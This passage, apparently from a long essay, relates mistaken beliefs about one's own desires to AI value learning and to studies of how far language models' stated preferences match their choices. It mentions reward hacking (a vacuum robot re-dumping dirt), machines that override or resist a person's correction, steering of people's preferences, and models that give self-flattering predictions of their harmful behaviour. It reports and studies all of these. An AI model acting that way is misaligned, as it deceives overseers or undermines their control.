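Campbell notes that many critics, including Steven Daskal, have doubted that Hume's opponents need Lewis's formulation. Socrates certainly does not need it, because his drinker chooses by how much good the wine seems to bring rather than by how confident he is that it is good. Broome's expected goodness is a much better model of this choice than Lewis's formula, and Lewis's argument does not apply to it.

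Decision theory does not establish that Socrates is right, either. A follower of Hume can accept Broome's formula, with the same numbers, and add that outcomes are good for Ada because she desires them, which reverses Socrates' order of explanation.

### When the belief is about oneself

Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that one could read "good" in these formulas as "satisfies my desires". Broome's thesis then requires a rational agent to desire a thing to the degree that she expects it to satisfy her desires. On this reading, Ada's belief that law is the better career is a belief about herself, and it is false if music would satisfy her desires more.

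When Ada was unsure which career she wanted more, she expected a satisfaction of 9.2 from law, so the thesis implies that she desired law to that degree. But the desire for law that she was trying to estimate had a strength of only 2. Her desire cannot have both strengths in the same sense.

One could insist that there is only one kind of desire and that a rational agent is never wrong about it. Bradley and Stefánsson mention that some subjectivists might deny that rational agents are uncertain about what will satisfy them. Ada would then be irrational no matter how carefully she had examined herself. That is hard to believe if people learn about their desires from evidence that can mislead them.

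More plausibly, the 9.2 measures her desire to sign, which depends on her beliefs about herself, and the 2 measures a desire that those beliefs are about. So what someone thinks best can still differ from what she wants, even if every desire to perform an action follows a belief about the good.

This reading would also make Archelaus's mistake like Ada's. He could be wrong to think the throne good only if having it would fail to satisfy his desires, and he would have to learn something about himself to find that out.

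## Inferring what people want when they state the wrong objective

In the *Second Alcibiades*, a dialogue handed down among Plato's works, Socrates warns Alcibiades, an ambitious young Athenian on his way to pray, that he could ask for something terrible and get it (translation at Perseus). One of his examples is Archelaus, the tyrant whom Polus thought so happy. Archelaus's favourite murdered him for the throne, expecting it to make him happy, and died in another plot a few days later. Other men wanted military command and ended up in exile, or prayed for children and later wished they had never had any.

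Plato probably did not write the dialogue. In *The Second Alcibiades* (2023), Tarrant dates it after the 320s BC and tentatively names Crantor, a later member of Plato's school, as its author.

In the dialogue *Alcibiades 2*, Alcibiades thinks only a madman would pray for harm, as Oedipus did when he cursed his sons. Socrates answers that Oedipus at least knew he was asking for something bad, whereas most people who pray for harm think it is good. He recommends an old poet's prayer, which asks Zeus to give people what is good whether or not they pray for it, and to keep harm away "even if we pray for it". Later, in Perseids' text of the dialogue, he adds that skill usually makes a wrong aim more dangerous. If Alcibiades decided to murder his guardian Pericles but could not recognise him, his ignorance would be a good thing. Socrates advises him to put off his sacrifice until someone has removed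 the mist from his soul.

Someone who gives a machine an objective is in much the same position as Alcibiades, except that the machine, unlike Zeus, does not know what is good for her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". Its examples include King Midas and a vacuum robot that is rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up, so it keeps dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats a gap between the stated objective and what the designer wants as normal, because what the designer wants is too complex to write down exactly.

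The robot's designer would reject her stated objective if she saw the result. By Aquinas's test, she brings about that result unwillingly if she took reasonable care. But she need not be wrong about her own desires, since she may know that she wants a clean floor.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that a machine should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. A reward function scores outcomes, much as a utility function does. In their example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, wants it to avoid the grass where possible, and writes the reward function accordingly. The robot then meets lava, which she hadn't thought about.

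They assume that a designer is more likely to write down a reward function the better it would make the robot behave, by her real standards, in the situations she had in mind:

P(stated reward, given the intended reward) ∝ exp(β*V*).

Here *V* is how much of the intended reward the robot would get in those situations by following the stated one, and β measures the designer's skill. The robot uses Bayes' theorem to infer the intended reward from the stated one.

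Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the robot gains 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each square of dirt and 3 for each square of grass. The stated reward happens to score lava like dirt. The robot considers two candidates for the intended reward, which differ only in the penalty for each square of lava.

| Route | If lava costs 1 | If lava costs 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training map: four squares of dirt | 6 | 6 |
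| Training map: three squares of grass | 1 | 1 |
| New map: two squares of dirt, one of lava | 7 | −92 |
| New map: six squares of dirt | 4 | 4 |

On the training map, the stated reward sends the robot along the dirt, a route worth 6 under either candidate. The engineer was therefore equally likely to write that reward whichever candidate she meant, so the robot's credences in the two don't change. The stated reward would be strong evidence against a third candidate, with a penalty of 3 for dirt and 1 for grass, because the dirt route would then be worth −2 and the grass route 7.

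A robot that takes the stated reward literally crosses the lava to get 7 instead of 4. A robot that considers both candidate rewards and maximises expected reward will also cross if it thinks the probability that lava carries a penalty of 100 is below 3/99, or about 3%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the way around. Comparing worst cases requires a common reference point for the candidates, much as Ada needed a common scale for her two possible utility functions. Of the reference points they tried, the average of what the robot would encounter in training worked best.

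In their simulations, 5% of the new map was lava, and the cautious robots hit it less often than literal ones, even though they had no way to identify it. All the robots did worse when they first had to classify every square as dirt, grass or target. A drawback of the cautious robot is that it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer about whatever it is unsure of.

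The method helps Ada much less, because she has not forgotten music. She has compared the two careers and named the wrong one. If she asked a machine to find her a job in law, it would infer that she had considered both careers and become confident, wrongly, that she preferred law.

### When the person does not know the reward

Hadfield-Menell's group described assistance games in a 2016 paper. In these games, a person and a robot share the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is at the start. The robot starts with probabilities for what it might be and updates them by watching her.

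Suppose a woman and a robot make paperclips and staples. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, but the robot doesn't know θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49 and she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, estimates it at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that takes this as a sign that she values them about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Both therefore have a reason to use her choice to teach the robot what she values.

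Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to let her overrule it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that in their version of the game, a robot always stays under the supervision of a fully rational person. If her rationality is limited, the robot stays under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility function.

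Recent work still usually assumes that the person knows her reward. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends assistance games to about 10^400 possible goals, far more than earlier studies considered, but the person still acts on her true goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also assumes that the human knows the objective. In case A, Ada would teach such a robot the utilities she believes she has. The better she taught it, the surer it would be that she wanted law. A robot that is sure of her reward and thinks her fallible has little reason to let her stop it when she begins to have doubts.

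*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the person already knows her reward. She learns it by trying things, and the robot sees what she asks for but not how much she enjoys it. Suppose a day of legal work always gives Ada 5 units of pleasure, while a day of playing music gives her 8 on average, but her first day of music goes badly and gives her 2. She then asks for law. A robot that supplies whatever she has requested most often may keep giving her law, so she never has the second day of music that might change her mind. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and robot like this can settle permanently on the worse option.

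A robot can do better if it treats her as still learning. It makes her try every option now and then, less and less often, and otherwise gives her the one she has requested most. If she most often requests whatever has gone best so far, they eventually settle on the best option. Chan and colleagues also found that a person who repeats whatever just went well, and switches after any disappointment, chooses poorly alone but is ideal to assist, because the robot can infer from each request how the last attempt went. Ada's robot should perhaps give more weight to how she reacts to a rehearsal than to what she says about her career.

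Helping someone is harder when their preferences respond to the help. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins, and proves fundamental limits on learning to assist without that restriction. If Baker is right that believing one wants something can strengthen the desire, a robot that encouraged Ada's belief might help make it true.

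### The same behaviour, opposite wants

All these methods assume something about how a person's choices relate to her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that nobody can learn this relation from her behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner contains all her rationality and biases, and turns the reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what she does in every situation. An observer who knows the whole policy still has to work out which planner and which reward function produced it.

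Any reward function is compatible with the observed policy, because some planner turns that reward into the policy, if only by ignoring the reward and always producing the policy. Let *R* be the reward that gives 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a rational planner with *R*, an anti-rational planner with −*R*, and a fixed policy with no reward all produce the same behaviour. The table applies this to Ada's signing and adds the original description of case A.

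| Planner | Reward | Does she sign against her will? |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest score | 1 for signing, 0 for refusing | No, she does what she most wants |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest score | −1 for signing, 0 for refusing | Yes, and she does everything else against her will too |
| Fixed: signs whatever the reward | 0 for both | No, she has no will to act against |
| Mistaken: picks what she believes scores highest | Higher for music than for law | She gives up what she most wants unwillingly |

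The observer cannot tell from Ada's behavior which row is correct. Asking her or collecting more data would not help, because the observer already knows her whole policy, which includes what she would do and say in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior cannot distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Reversing a sensible account of a person takes only two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward, so the reversed account is almost equally simple. The rational, anti-rational and fixed accounts also cannot be much longer than the shortest account there is, because running a sensible account's planner on its reward gives the person's policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three.

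They also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account is longer than the three simple ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. The argument depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language that expresses the sensible account in a single symbol, but ordinary languages have no such symbol. An error could also be very harmful. Whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, the loss under some reward function it cannot rule out is at least half the largest possible loss.

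We reject the suggestion that Ada is anti-rational because of what we already assume about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", and think people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. One such assumption might be that people usually get what they want in simple, familiar choices, which excludes the anti-rational row. Smithies's theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to enjoy imagining it. If Ada enjoys imagining a life of playing more than a life in the law, his theory would favour the mistaken row over the rational one. Someone who rejected his theory could accept every fact about her behaviour and still disagree.

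Evidence about how she reaches her decisions might help. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a strong hand that only four tens can beat, and Bob is betting confidently. She will call if she wants his money and judges from the cards that she will win. She will also call if she wants Bob himself, hopes to flatter him by losing, and judges from his manner that she will lose. Reading the program that produced her decision could reveal which explanation is right, but only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that, and a human brain has no such labels.

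Assuming that people are irrational is also dangerous, because a machine that infers that Ada's planner is faulty can often get a higher score on her supposed reward by overriding her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework has no concept of self-determination to count against this. Berlin's objection to coercing people in the name of a real self also applies, even if the machine has inferred her reward correctly.

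### Assuming particular mistakes

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) explicitly assumes that agents may have false beliefs about the world and may discount future rewards by dividing their value by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is how strongly they discount. If *k* is 1 and *d* is in days, an agent takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow (worth 110/2 = $55 to her now). She also prefers $110 in 31 days (110/32, or about $3.44) to $100 in 30 days (100/31, or about $3.23), but when the thirtieth day arrives, she prefers the $100.

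An agent who doesn't foresee such reversals takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe and goes into a donut shop on the way. One who foresees them takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop. But an agent on the longer route might instead be heading for a noodle shop that she doesn't know is closed. The program calculates how probable each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases is, given the route. In one case, an agent eats donuts on two occasions out of three, and the program still assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the cafe. Without the assumption about discounting, it infers that she prefers donuts.

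Evans and colleagues also showed the two routes to 120 people, who had already seen signs that the agent preferred the cafe. The participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she was giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This shows that the program's assumptions are close to people's, but not that either set of assumptions is correct.

The false beliefs in these models concern things like closed shops, but one could add agents with false beliefs about their own rewards. Suppose a program starts with a credence of 0.9 that Ada wants law and 0.1 that she wants music but mistakenly believes she wants law. It assumes that someone who wants law misses an application deadline 10% of the time, and someone who only thinks she does misses it 50% of the time. After two missed deadlines, the odds are 0.9 × 0.01 to 0.1 × 0.25, or 9 to 25, so its credence that she wants music rises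 to about 0.74. But the missed deadlines cannot confirm the 50% figure, which is an assumption about how a hidden desire affects behaviour.

Sometimes there may be no definite preference to infer. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, without letting people say that they cannot compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a machine, since she may choose one today and the other tomorrow. They conclude that the machine must be able to represent incomplete preferences. If Ada could not compare the two careers, a machine without this ability might treat her changes of mind as errors about a desire she does not have. Adding $100 to the lawyer's salary would help to show whether she valued the careers equally or could not compare them. If she valued them equally, the money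 would decide the matter, but if she could not compare them, she would probably keep wavering.

### What people would want if they knew more

A machine could instead aim at what people would want under better conditions. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an AI would predict what humanity as a whole would want if people were better informed, could think faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then derive its utility function from the wishes that converged. This resembles the poet's prayer to Zeus, but it appeals to people's own idealised wishes, whereas the poet appeals to what is good.

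Yudkowsky presented the proposal as unfinished. He wrote in May 2004 that it should not be badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. He then added that the insight had taken two days.

The main objection is that people's values may not converge. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this problem alongside the enormous difficulty of building such a system. People might still disagree however much they knew. Even one person's wishes could depend on the order in which she learned things. If Ada first learned in full detail what forty years in an orchestra are like, she might become so devoted to music that nothing she later learned about law could attract her. If she learned about law first, the reverse could happen. The conditions can also conflict. Knowing more might draw Ada towards music, but if she wishes she wanted to be a lawyer,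 becoming more like the person she wishes she were would draw her towards law. An AI could restrict itself to acting where every extrapolation agrees, but then it might have no career advice for Ada.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes, more modestly, that a system should not, on average, worsen the factual errors that people's preferences depend on, and that it may help to reduce them where there is reliable evidence. In earlier work, the same researchers found that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' educational preferences, and that correcting the theories changes those preferences. The proposal works best for mistakes that someone can check independently. It would help if Ada had the wrong idea of what lawyers do all day, but it is much harder to find reliable evidence of which career she wants more.

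Even true information can change what a person wants, so a machine that corrects people's beliefs also influences their desires. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that nobody has found a principled way to distinguish good counsel from manipulation. One suggestion it considers is that a machine counsels someone if it moves her towards what she would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, and manipulates her if it moves her away. The post treats this as worth considering but leaves open how to train a machine to care about it. The suggestion also assumes that her reflection would always lead to the same conclusion. If Ada could settle on either career depending on which facts she considered first, a machine could steer her towards either one by choosing the order, without telling her anything false.

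## Language models whose stated preferences differ from their choices

Language models may also be wrong about their own preferences. Researchers have repeatedly found that models' descriptions of their values and habits do not match what the models do. But this mismatch alone does not show that a model is mistaken about itself in the way Ada is. For that, the model would need a stable preference, so that it chose in much the same way when the wording or order of the options changed. It would also need to believe something false about that preference, not merely say something false when asked.

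Both requirements depend on assumptions about minds. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use "preference" only for a disposition to choose one thing over another, which is close to Heathwood's behavioural sense of wanting. On Smithies's theory, such a disposition would be a desire only if the model could take pleasure in imagining things, and Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. As for belief, Agolli (2026) points out in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that a model may produce two conflicting sentences just because it received two different prompts. Agolli would attribute a belief only if the agent used it as a premise in further reasoning and acted on it. Ada's belief that she wants to be a lawyer meets this standard in case A, because it leads her to sign with the firm.

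### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles that models endorse with their choices in concrete scenarios. They wrote 23 questions about principles, paraphrased each one ten times, and paired each with several scenarios. The model always had to pick one of two answers. A model that endorses a principle in 90% of the paraphrases and follows it in 50% of the scenarios has a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 had a deviation of 1, the largest possible.

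Many of these deviations need not involve any error about oneself. One question is whether people put physical attractiveness ahead of financial success when they choose a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter and says whether he likes Veronica or Flora, who is better looking but earns less. Since the model answers first about people in general and then on Peter's behalf, the two answers could differ and both be right. Another question is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and one of its scenarios involves a driverless car that can save five people by hitting two. Answering yes does not commit anyone to an answer about the car.

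One example comes closer to acting against one's own judgment. A model is asked in general whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and in specific scenarios to choose a pronoun for a nurse and an engineer. If it says yes to the general question but picks "she" for the nurse and "he" for the engineer, it seems to ignore its own principle. But it can choose only between "she" and "he", so neither answer alone shows a stereotype.

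### When a model may answer "it depends"

Forcing a choice can make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflict. They ranked the values once by each model's statements and once by its choices, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

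| Statements | Choices | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Forced | Higher; about 0.7 for the same model |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models can give neutral answers in their stated preferences, weak comparisons drop out and the remaining ones predict forced choices much better. The last row is weaker evidence of a collapse in self-knowledge than it appears, because Mahajan and colleagues discard neutral answers before ranking the values, and many models gave few other answers. In the abstract comparisons, between 48% and 100% of a model's answers were neutral. A model that says "it depends" about truthfulness and privacy, and then favours truthfulness in some dilemmas and privacy in others, has described itself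 fairly accurately.

The researchers also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, and ran the dilemmas again. The correlation often fell, and it fell consistently for Claude models. The rankings therefore do not seem to guide choice the way Ada's belief does in case A, although a list of sixteen values may not help much with a particular dilemma.

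### Evidence of stable preferences

Wang and colleagues object that the choices in Gu's experiment were hypothetical. They made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. A model might have to choose between converting 20 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius and converting 40. Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks like this one than for creative tasks, like writing metaphors, that required the same length of output. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers the asker would not welcome.

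More capable models were less likely to violate transitivity by choosing in cycles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. For questions drawn from the website Quora, the correlation between capability and such cycles was −0.67. But some models tended to pick whichever option came in a certain position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for the Quora questions and −0.25 for workplace tasks, where it was no longer significant. The experiment is good evidence that models have some stable dispositions to choose, but it does not test whether they describe these dispositions correctly.

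A consistent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The rankings they inferred predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model won. Other models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Work done for an outcome the model had ranked high beat work done for one it had ranked low 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. In a separate comparison, work done with a prompt urging the model to do well beat work done without that urging 76.8% of the time.

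These rankings are poor evidence of desire under the action-based theory. Work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against work for no stated cause, so the models responded to some imaginary consequences. This weakens the objection that they did not take the sponsor seriously.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in games. Imperfect decision-making is another possible source of the mismatch. Preferences inferred from models' answers to direct questions mispredicted outcomes in the final round, most consistently how much money the model itself received. Nothing follows the final round, so planning for later rounds cannot explain this gap.

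### Misreported weights and misreported reasons

A choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences, so Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, measured the two separately. They gave models medical cases and asked how likely the patient was to have a certain condition. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. From the answers they inferred how heavily the model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm.

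Suppose an agent who cannot defer says that a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm. She should then diagnose illness whenever its probability *p* satisfies 4*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.2. If she diagnoses it only when *p* > 0.5, her choices weight the two errors equally, and she has misreported her preferences. Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions were fairly consistent, but that every model struggled to describe the weights that best explained its decisions. The models also struggled to adopt different weights when told to.

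In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or software products and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and each was better than the other on at least one. They used a model's choices in 400 problems for each theme to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, then tested the estimates on 100 new problems.

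In their analysis, an attribute contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. The "driver" is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1.5. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is one level better on safety, and they are otherwise equal, A scores 0.5 higher, so A is the predicted choice and efficacy is the driver.

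The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute that the language model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. The models were not naming attributes at random, because when one of the four was irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, they almost never named it. The method could account for about half of the mismatches. When the weights predict the wrong option, the driver favours an option that the language model rejected, so any attribute that favours the option it chose counts as a mismatch.

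Freedman and Toni conclude that the models behave as if they had stable priorities but have limited ability to say what these are. A model that names the wrong attribute may be right about which drug it prefers but is mistaken about why it chose it, much as the shoppers who bought stockings were mistaken about the influence of position.

### Giving a model a preference to report

Researchers can train a model to have new preferences instead of having to discover its existing ones. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices made by 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character weighed five features, such as ceiling height, using random weights between −100 and 100 that the models could not guess by common sense. The training examples showed only the choices. In separate conversations, the researchers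 then asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature when choosing for a character.

| Reports compared with the weights used in choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reports from the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the researchers had not taught, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
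| The same, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The figures are correlations. The last two rows show that training on reports also improved the models' reports of weights they already used for other characters. But the preferences belong to Macbeth and the other characters, so a wrong report is a mistake about how the model chooses on their behalf.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models and tracked how they changed during training. Early in training, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters already correlated at 0.82 with the weights it was learning, but its reports correlated at about 0.25 with its choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the final correlation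 between reports and choices was negative.

The explanation may be where a model stores a preference. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the accurate version of the large model relied on layers about five or six places earlier than the inaccurate version did. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for the parts that put information into words to use it. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model, its reports became much more accurate.

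They also distinguish a *faithful* report, which is accurate, from a *grounded* one, which is caused partly by the process it describes. In 32 matched pairs of models, they compared the parts of the network that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, which suggests that accurate models use some of the same stored information for both tasks.

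### Are the descriptions about the model itself?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured 12 models' behaviour in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict it. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, for each of many academic subjects. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour.

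| Predictions made after seeing the exact test questions | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---:|
| The model's answers about itself | 0.24 |
| Its answers about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |

A model's answers also fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. The clearest effect of asking a model about itself was that its predictions became more flattering, with harmful behaviour predicted about 15 percentage points less often than when the question was about AI agents in general. Ada would be doing something similar if, when asked what she wants, she described what ambitious students usually want and made it sound a little nobler. The most advanced models tested did not predict their own behaviour significantly better than smaller models did.

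Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models partly described how they used to act. On Baker's account, by contrast, a belief about oneself can change a desire so that the belief becomes true.

These results are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues, who asked about the weights a model applies within a single choice. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations, and suggest that a model may not represent such rates anywhere while it processes any one prompt.

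A model's report about itself may be accurate without coming from introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) count a report as introspective only if it depends on internal states that one could not work out from the input, and the model represents those states *as* its own. They say that Plunkett's models may instead have stored a fact about themselves during training and retrieved it when asked. Plunkett and colleagues do not rule this out.

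More direct tests have the same problem. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted a concept into Claude models' internal activity and asked whether they noticed anything. The best models detected and identified the concept about 20% of the time. But when Singh and colleagues used an ordinary prompt to push four open models towards a concept, the models often reported that someone had tampered with their internal activity. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

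However, an agent can form a mistaken belief about itself without introspection. Ada may have picked up her belief from her parents, and a model could likewise have stored false information about itself. Even a general belief could be enough if the model applied it to itself, just as a woman may believe she is a bad driver only because she believes everyone her age is.

### Keeping a conclusion one judges unjustified

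Agolli considers a different conflict, epistemic akrasia, in which an agent believes something while also believing that its present evidence does not justify that belief. In Agolli's main example, an AI agent soundly infers from source code that attackers could exploit one of the code's functions. A reliable reviewer warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but finds no particular error. The part of the agent that assesses its work accepts the warning, yet the agent keeps its conclusion.

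Agolli argues that an obvious remedy, a veto that removes every conclusion the self-assessment rejects, can make the agent worse. Suppose the process that decides whether to keep a conclusion uses an internal signal of sound reasoning that is unavailable to the self-assessment, and the self-assessment has some evidence of its own. In 1,000 cases where the agent has received a warning, the results might be as follows.

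| | Reasoning was sound | Reasoning was defective |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keeps the conclusion and judges it justified | 38 | 1 |
| Keeps the conclusion but judges it unjustified | 57 | 44 |
| Gives up the conclusion | 5 | 855 |

If the agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses one for each defective conclusion it keeps, it scores 95 − 45 = 50 without the veto. Using the veto lowers the score to 37. The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but the veto changes the result only in the 101 cases in the middle row, and there it is wrong 57 times. The self-assessment is still useful. Conclusions in the middle row are much more likely to be defective than those in the top row, so the agent should check them before reporting them.

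In another example, an auditing agent sees two entries with the same identifier and concludes that someone paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. This agent is like Bea, whose judgment is right, while the first is more like Huck Finn, whose judgment is wrong. We can't tell from the conflict alone which kind an agent is, so training its conclusions and self-assessments to agree could damage whichever was better.

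Agolli does not claim that any existing system fits the first example. One study Agolli cites found that a classifier reading a model's internal states separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than the model's own assessments did (0.85 against 0.74, where 0.5 is chance). But the study tested whether answers were true, not whether the reasoning was sound. Agolli proposes a two-part test. Changing the internal signal should change which conclusions the agent keeps but not how it assesses them. Changing the reviewer's record should change the assessments but not which conclusions the agent keeps when the signal is strong.

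### Which results resemble Ada's mistake?

In case B, Ada's choices follow one preference while she sincerely claims another. Several of the experiments have at least this outline.

| Study | Did it show a stable preference? | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | No, small changes in a scenario could reverse the choice | Usually neither; the pronoun example resembles akrasia |
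| Mahajan and colleagues | Not when models could give neutral answers | Neither |
| Zhou and Ackerman | In choices between outcomes, but not in effort | Neither |
| Yamin and colleagues | To a fair degree | Case B |
| Freedman and Toni | To a fair degree | Neither, since the mistake is about reasons |
| Atkinson and colleagues, early in training | Yes, on behalf of characters | Case B |
| Blandfort and Pawar | It showed stable patterns of behaviour, not all of them preferences | Case B at most, if the model applies a generic description to itself |

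The early version of Atkinson's model is the closest match to case B, because the researchers knew which weights it was learning and could show that its choices followed them while its reports did not. But Ada thinks she ought to choose law because she believes she wants it, and nothing suggests that the model judged that it should choose by the weights it reported. Without such a judgment, the mismatch between its choices and its reports is not akrasia either.

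Researchers could adapt Agolli's test to find out whether such a model has a false belief about its preferences. They would change the stored weights and check that the choices changed but the reports did not. They would then give the model false evidence about its preferences and see whether it used the resulting report elsewhere, such as when advising another system on which tasks to assign it. If it did but its own choices stayed the same, it would behave much like Ada in case B. If it also began to choose according to the false report, it would behave like Ada in case A.
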